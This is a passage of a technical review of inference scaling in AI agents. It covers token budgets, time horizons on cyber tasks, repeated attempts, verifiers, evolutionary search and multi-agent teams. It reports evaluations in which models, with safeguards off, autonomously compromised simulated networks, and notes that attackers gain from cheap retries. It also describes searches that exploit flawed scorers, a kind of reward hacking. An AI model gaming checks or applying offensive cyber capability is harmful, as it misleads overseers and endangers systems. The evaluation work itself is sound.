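where $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the human time. Suppose the cheapest successful run on a two-hour task takes 2 million tokens. A 20-hour task would then need at least 20 million if $k = 1$ and about 10 million if $k = 0.7$, since $10^{0.7}$ is about 5. A cap of 5 million would leave room for one wasted attempt of that size at the shorter task but would rule out the longer one completely.

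AISI also gives a quick scale of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rises faster than the fitted exponent implies. At $k = 1$, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the quick scale suggests about a thousand times as many, so it is best read as very loose. The company network gives a more concrete check. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours (the earlier paper estimated 14), and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per human hour.

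The fit includes only tasks that some agent solved. It therefore leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than evaluators allowed, which probably makes the fitted exponent too low. The relation is also a poor guide to differences in token use between tasks of similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks with human difficulty ratings and found a modest rank correlation of 0.32. Of the tasks that people rated as taking under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The two results are compatible because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task and compared tasks over a much wider range of lengths.

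An exponent $k$ near 1 also affects how to interpret the growing token use of recent agents. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that agents may use more tokens because they take on bigger jobs or because they spend more relative to what a person would cost on the same job. Only the second kind of growth stops producing progress when AI becomes as expensive as human labour. With $k$ at 1, tokens per hour of human work stay constant as tasks get longer, and with $k$ below 1 they fall.

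### The time horizon at two budgets

A time horizon depends on the token cap because models run out of tokens on long tasks first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and estimated that the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI knew the cap understated what models could do, but kept it so that models from different years stayed comparable, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. For instance, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and solved the sixth every time without it.

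In July AISI compared time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the 80% horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the growth trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The increase from 2 to 14 hours is 2.8 doublings, or six to eight months of progress at the slower rate.

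The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and experts had estimated most of the human times without timing anyone. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The steeper trend also depends partly on the same few long tasks.

In a separate study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon also rose, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, according to the study's summary page, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the original budget as 2 million. Some of the increase would have appeared without a larger budget, because rerunning only the failures also gives the model another chance at each of them.

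### Software, mathematics and medicine

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All the models used the same simple ReAct scaffold with compaction and could submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the top of the usual range to the experiment's cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which allows a fairer comparison because the budget grew by a much larger factor on some benchmarks than on others.

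| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 (±1.0) | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 (±0.3) | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 (±11.0) | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 (±10.4) | about 6 |
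| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (±0.4) | about 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, which looks nearly flat in the fourth column only because 7.3 million tokens is already close to the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, however, had almost levelled off, which fits METR's finding that Claude Code gained little from a larger budget. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

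AISI's July post reports a much larger gain of about 25% across the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. The difference comes from the starting token budget. Evaluators miss a large gain if they test software agents at the low end of the usual range, below 1 million tokens, but miss little if they test at the high end.

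On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools for looking things up or testing answers, so more thinking could add little. McFadyen and colleagues also say the automated grader may have been unable to detect further improvement.

On several benchmarks, older models stopped improving at smaller token budgets than newer ones. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off while most later models were still improving. McFadyen and colleagues attribute newer models' advantage mainly to reach (solving harder tasks) and reliability (solving the same task more often). Across the six benchmarks they analysed, newer models reached more tasks on all six and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

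Studies differ somewhat on whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. AISI's curves suggest that they do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the curves move up over time and the largest useful budget grows, but it found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another model's compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to match it. Whether or not the gain per token is rising, a budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

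### Why feedback matters

Extra tokens help most when the agent can find out whether its work is right. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by running every task under two conditions. In one, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, the difference between the gains with and without feedback was not statistically significant.

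SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench agents can run code, so they get some feedback even when they aren't told whether their answers are correct, while a model answering an exam question gets none. When models weren't told whether their answers were correct, most runs ended well before the token budget ran out. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, at least 92% of these runs stopped because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, 34% used up their tokens.

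These scores count a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. Scores levelled off when the model reasoned for longer, and also when it wrote many programs and only the best was kept. The second method stayed at 86.7% (13 of the 15 tasks), even though the researchers used the real tests to pick the best program. When the model saw the test results and revised its program, it solved all 15. A failed test shows the model an input its program mishandled, which it can't learn from rereading its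 own work. The same tests guided the revisions and determined the final score, so a user with incomplete tests may not get the same result.

Bad feedback can lead to worse results than no feedback. In the same study, feedback from a model that judged slides from screenshots made their layouts worse, because a screenshot cuts off anything that runs over the edge. Feedback from a program that measured the position of each element led to better layouts.

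Some agents also fail to use the tokens they have. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn a language model's skill at a task into a program that takes little compute to run. Of 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete, and one agent submitted a partial set of answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Rerunning the 21 runs that had hit the limit and letting them exceed it only reduced the number of runs that fell short of the original model's performance from 48 to 47. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee better results either. On the circuit-design tasks of *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34 million.

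### When a long run slows down

AISI's curves show that longer runs help, but starting a new run might use the same tokens better. Liu, Mang and colleagues looked for the point where it does. They gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program or packing shapes, where a solution can always improve. They recorded every solution the agents submitted, compared solutions in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

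All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At first, several improved faster than they would have by making independent attempts and keeping the best, but across all the problems together, every agent had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, Kimi K2.7 fell below it at about 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens among three runs on that problem scored 264 Elo points higher than one long run, so the three runs would win about 82% of comparisons. Ten shorter runs did worse than either.

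A possible reason is that an agent commits to an approach early and spends its remaining tokens refining it. Human results suggest that this is avoidable. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the best contestants improved faster with each doubling of time. On one contest that the researchers recreated, the top ten people overtook the agents within days. The result comes from only 14 problems, none of which has a final answer. On FrontierMath, where an answer is right or wrong, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the newest models did slightly better with one long run than with ten short ones.

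### What long runs cost

The strongest evidence on very long runs comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against a set of visible tests. It succeeds only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test, including hidden ones. The 25 programs range from small command-line utilities to bioinformatics tools, and the scaffold is a simple ReAct loop with an editor and compaction.

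Software benchmarks often limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions did not strictly solve the task, because they failed one of 2,001 tests, but that test concerned a minor command. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A $10 limit would have ended both runs almost at the start.

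Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026 with a 56% solve rate, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark's developers estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). The models had probably seen much of the original code in training. Memory alone does not explain the results, because agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

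AISI's cyber runs were much cheaper. At its limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each, so at $10 a run, 100 tasks with five runs each cost $5,000 per model. Evaluators may be able to spend less by using fewer tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues' statistical model could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation allowed for up to 27 billion tokens. It could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often what safety evaluators most want to know.

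Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce six, and ten at $40 produce seven. The cost per success is $20 at the smallest budget, about $17 at the middle one, and about $57 at the largest. The middle budget is best for someone who wants the task done cheaply. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at all should look at the largest budget, since a well-funded user may be willing to pay $57 per success.

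If the price of tokens drops to a tenth, a person who could afford 10 million tokens can afford 100 million, and on AISI's company network that increase raised progress by up to 59% with no new model and no extra skill. Newer models can lower the cost further. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models completed its hardest simulated network in every finished run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attack on a real company would be harder, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

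## Repeated attempts, checkers and search

A user can put a large token budget into one long run or into many separate attempts at the same task. Separate attempts need almost no scaffold, only a loop that resends the prompt. Perhaps only one of the answers will be right, so the gain depends on how often the model succeeds and on how well a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The gain from independent attempts

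Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and 100 attempts, this is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

The formula is correct for a single task, but benchmarks report averages over many tasks, and putting an average into it overstates the gain. If a model averages 2% because it always solves 2 tasks in every 100 and never solves the other 98, a hundred attempts at each task still solve 2%. In a milder case, success rates average 2% but are spread evenly between 0 and 4%, and a hundred attempts solve about 76% of the tasks.

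*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in data from small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems fell far more slowly. The paper proves that very hard problems cause this slower decline. If the density of single-attempt success rates $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after a large number of attempts $n$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-b}$. With $b = 1$, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved, while with $b = 0.3$ they leave half as many.

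The slowdown is clear in newer models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Formula applied to the 29% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | almost 100% |

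Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none of them, but that doesn't prove it couldn't. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average, and 132 attempts have only about a 12% chance of producing a solution.

A new tool helped more than repeated attempts did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's collection with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs added one. But tools do not always expand the set of questions a model can answer. In *Selecting or Solving?*, a 2026 study of questions about videos, an on-demand loop for gathering evidence did not change the share of questions with at least one right answer.

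Repeated attempts can also hide differences in reliability between models. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. OpenAI's Sol solved 8 tasks in all eight attempts, 12 in some and 5 in none. Grok solved 1 in all eight, 19 in some and 5 in none. Someone who could pick out the successful attempts would complete 20 tasks with either model.

### Recognising a right answer

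Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, separate coverage, the share of problems for which some attempt is right, from precision, the ability to identify that attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

At $p = 2\%$, 10,000 attempts give 200 right answers and 9,800 wrong ones. A checker with $f = 5\%$ accepts all 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. With $f = 0.1\%$, it accepts about 10 wrong ones, and 95% of the accepted answers are right.

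The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so an accepted answer is no more likely to be right when a system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The system is only more likely to return an answer. The success rate does have a large effect, and on a harder task with $p = 0.1\%$, only half of the answers the strict checker accepts are right.

Rejecting good answers is a smaller problem. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, its mistaken rejections cost only extra attempts.

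In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested these effects on short programming tasks. They had models write at least 50 programs per task, kept those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and ran them through a much larger set of tests. The programs kept from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also penalized each faulty program that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because faulty programs commonly pass on the problems that need many attempts. The models are old, but the argument applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

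Automatic checkers can also accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions by comparing automatic marking of final answers with marking by people who read the working. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two, and the gap was larger on harder problems.

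### Voting and choosing the best of many

Majority voting needs no checker, because the system submits the most common answer, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. If the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, extra votes make success nearly certain, but they make failure nearly certain if one wrong answer appears in 40%. Voting makes a model more reliable when the right answer is already its most common one, and it rarely helps when the right answer appears in only 2% of attempts.

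Best-of-$n$ selection submits whichever of $n$ answers a trained verifier rates highest. This method produced the gain of more than 26 on maths word problems. Training a verifier only on final answers rewards it for approving lucky guesses, which is why Davidson and colleagues credit further gains to verifiers trained on each step of a solution. Generating more candidates also produces more wrong answers that the verifier might overrate.

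Brown and colleagues compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, with the scores from voting and from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). For Llama-3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% at 10,000, while the best score from either method rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, combined a checker with a kind of vote. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem but could submit only ten. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), running the example tests in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of the programs, which could still leave tens of thousands. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest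 groups, since correct programs behave alike but wrong ones fail in many ways. With this method, increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million raised the largest model's solve rate from 21.0% to 34.2%.

A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 100 times as much training compute. The smaller model used about 1/31 as much computation per token, so its million samples took roughly 33 times as much computation per problem as the larger model's thousand.

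A more recent experiment isolates the step of choosing among attempts. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B write five programs for each of about a thousand coding problems, repeated this three times, and compared ways of picking one program from each set of five. The table covers 2,888 sets.

| Method of choosing | Solved | Wrong first answers replaced by right ones | Right first answers replaced by wrong ones |
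|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first program | 72.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Smaller model from another family chooses | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Run tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family chooses | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Run the problem's public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect choice | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The public tests captured more than two thirds of the possible gain. They classified 93% of individual programs correctly, compared with 53% for the model-written tests, which tend to miss the same cases as the programs. Models acting as judges replaced many wrong answers with right ones, but they also replaced right answers with wrong ones at least about half as often.

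The possible gain was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All five answers were the same in 88% of cases, so always picking the best one would have added only 3 points, and a model choosing among them lowered the score by 1.7. These limits apply only to choosing among existing answers, because a system that returns test results to the model can produce new ones.

### Tree search over partial solutions

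A system that chooses only among finished answers wastes computation completing attempts that went wrong early. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps, an evaluator rates the resulting partial solutions, and the system continues from the promising ones.

One test case for a method called Tree of Thoughts is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose $10-4=6$, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and $10 \times 13 = 130$, which leaves 4, 9 and 130. The model rates whether 24 still looks reachable from each position, and the search drops the second. From the first, $13-9=4$ leaves 6 and 4, and $6 \times 4 = 24$.

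Checking each step could greatly reduce the work needed. In the earlier ten-step problem, where each step succeeds half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If a perfect judge could check every step, the system would need about two tries per step, or 20 in all. In practice the judge is often the same model. If it accepts every right step and 20% of the wrong ones, each accepted step is right with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or 83%, and all ten are right only 16% of the time. That is still far better than one in 1,024, but a user would need a reliable final check to know which runs had succeeded.

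Tree of Thoughts beat step-by-step prompting and majority voting on the three small puzzle and writing tasks its designers chose. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used more than 100 times the compute of a single step-by-step answer on the Game of 24, so the fair comparison is with about 100 independent attempts. The evidence for such methods is weaker on realistic work. Neither METR's action-picking scaffold for GPT-4 nor the search methods that Brilliantov and colleagues tested on models able to run code produced a significant gain.

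### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also builds on earlier attempts, but it works with complete programs and uses a score from a computer in place of a model's opinion. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a rough starting program and a scoring program.
2. The system draws a parent program and a few others from a database of past attempts, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
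3. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code.
4. The scoring program runs the result, usually on easy tests before expensive ones.
5. The new program enters the database with its score, and the better programs supply the parents for later rounds.

One example problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program outputs each circle's centre and radius. The scorer checks that no circles overlap or cross the square's edge, then adds up the radii.

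AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method for this case. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For most of them, it evolved a program that searched for solutions within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one slow call to a language model could set off millions of quick trials. On one easier problem, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder one, the small model never found the best constructions. Expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the results, and in one case merely telling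 the system that a better result was possible led it to find one.

Those results come from a whole system, so they do not establish that the evolution caused them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method got $20 of Gemini 2.5 calls per problem. The first simple method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a difference of a problem or two means little, but ShinkaEvolve had no clear advantage over the simpler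 methods.

Rewriting the problem helped far more. On one inequality, every method improved the published bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason in the records of 121 runs. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one. Most rounds went into dead-end branches, and about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common change was to numerical settings, but changing the algorithm or using an outside library was more likely to raise the score.

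A language model may not be the best source of changes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for quantum error-correcting codes. A conventional genetic algorithm beat the language model's search by 47% on the amount of information the codes could store, using 14,000 evaluations to the model's 213,000. But on a measure that also counted protection against errors, the language model's best code was about three times as good as the codes that another genetic algorithm found in the cases where the model had failed.

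*AgentDiscover* (2026) drops the fixed loop and lets an agent decide what to try next, while a separate program still does the scoring.

### Why the gains concentrate in code and proof

In the formula for accepted answers, the gain from many attempts remains only if $f$ is small compared with $p$. Proof checkers come closest to meeting this condition. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so coverage turns directly into solved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses this kind of checking, with 68 open problems stated in Lean that a system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The remaining risk is that a formal statement does not mean what the mathematician intended.

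Programs can also check the results of searches for mathematical objects. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. A short program can check each grid exactly.

Software tests are less strict, but they are fast and often good. With 250 attempts per task, Brown and colleagues raised an open model's result on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% to 56%. The 56% measures coverage, because the same tests picked the winning attempt and graded it. The tests for 11.3% of the tasks gave inconsistent results on the same code. Five attempts with the open model solved 29.6% of the tasks and cost about a fifth as much as one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%.

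The speed and price of a check matter as well as its accuracy. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Because of speed and price, repeated attempts are probably more useful in hacking than in laboratory biology. An attacker learns within seconds whether an exploit has opened a system, so a 2% success rate can be enough. Someone with 100 candidate laboratory procedures has to carry them out to find out which work. An evaluator who gives each hacking task a single attempt may therefore report a success rate far below what a patient attacker would get.

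### Searches that exploit a flawed checker

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, which is reasonable when attempts are independent and hit a checker's flaws by chance. But an evolutionary search builds new programs from high-scoring ones, so once one program benefits from a flaw, its descendants do too.

Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One source was approximate checks. If a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer checks only a grid of points, the search can find one that dips below zero between them. In the work on quantum codes, the fast program that estimated error protection gave values that were too high, and these steered the search until a slower exact method exposed the errors.

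Overfitting can also happen when the scorer works correctly. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved on the public tests of programming contests and scored them on the private tests that decide the contest. Two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both raised their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

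Random noise has a similar effect, which matters when a program designs scaffolds. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches that wrote agent scaffolds and kept the one that scored best on competition mathematics. With three evaluations per scaffold, the scores were so noisy that every automated search chose a scaffold worse than a plain majority vote. The winners' apparent advantage shrank when the researchers tested each one ten times.

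The usual protection is to apply a stricter check to whatever the search returns. Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems on a problem about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked for every case, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof relied on mathematics too advanced for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

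## Teams of agents working on one task

When agents attempt a task independently, each run starts from nothing, so anything found in a failed run is lost. Agents in a team can divide the job, check one another's work and share what they find. But they use tokens on messages, and a message rarely contains all the information the sender had. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 controlled setups and found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. AI developers have reported far more impressive results from much bigger teams, but without a comparison group.

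### Four ways to organise a team

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents: three agents each attempt the whole task, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Coordinator and workers: a lead agent splits the task among three workers, reads their reports and decides what to do next, for up to five rounds.
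- Peers: three agents with no leader exchange findings and arguments for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of naming every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent would search for them one after another, and the results would overflow its context window long before it finished. Ten agents could take six or seven companies each and work at the same time, without filling their context windows with one another's search results. A second agent can also catch mistakes that the first overlooked.

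The losses come from messages between agents. If a worker reads 50,000 tokens and sends back a 500-token report, the coordinator gets a text 1% as long as what the worker read. The worker leaves out details that looked unimportant, even ones that another worker's findings would have made decisive. Communication also grows faster than the team, since three peers form three pairs and ten form 45. In Kim and colleagues' data, total turns rose roughly as $(n+0.5)^{1.724}$ for $n$ agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. When the budget is fixed, every message leaves less of it for the task.

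### The same budget for one agent or several

Each of the 260 setups combined one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, Finance Agent (financial questions for a junior analyst), Workbench (office jobs with 16 tools), BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across many websites) and PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft). Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same for every arrangement and tried to give each the same amount of computation.

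The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models. The last column gives the relative change, which is how the paper reports its main results.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
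| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The largest relative gain, 80.8%, was a rise of 28 points, and the largest relative loss, 70.0%, was the 40-point drop for independent agents on PlanCraft. Peers did best on Workbench (66.4%) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%), but beat a single agent by only about 3 points. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

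Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran short of turns before examining either in depth. When a coordinator divided the work, one worker covered news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and none needed the others' results to start. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite and crafts the wall. The coordinator gave one worker the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see. A third did the crafting, and only that worker's job was necessary. Each step in PlanCraft also changes what the next step has to work with, so agents that work separately lose track of the state.

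SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench each had only 20 tasks per setup, so the score for any single setup has a margin of error of about 20 points. The averages in the table are more reliable because each covers eight models, but the small differences on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence in either direction.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 results. In the part of it that concerns team size, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

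$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above its average. The benefit reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone allows the crossing point to lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number is significant by an ordinary test ($p = 0.004$), but not after correcting for correlation between results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$). Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's score is significant in both tests. However, that term shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better, not that their advantage shrinks.

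Team gains must shrink somewhat as the single-agent score rises, since a team cannot add more than 10 points to a score of 90%. Results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus also fit the pattern. The best team added 3 points for GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, and 14 points each for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which scored 36% and 34%. But a coordinator lowered performance on Terminal-Bench, where the single-agent score is below the threshold, and peers helped slightly on Workbench, where it is well above. Whether the task divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how hard it is for one agent.

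On setups left out of the fitting, the full equation explains about 37% of the variation in success ($R^2 = 0.373$). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures explain almost no additional variation. The full equation does pick the best arrangement for 87% of held-out setups, compared with 54% for a rule based on model ability alone. For the three newer models, however, it always picked the hybrid, which was never the best.

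### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a coordinator limited this to 4.4. The first figure does not necessarily mean that uncoordinated teams made 17 times as many mistakes. The table compares these factors with how often each arrangement failed across all six benchmarks.

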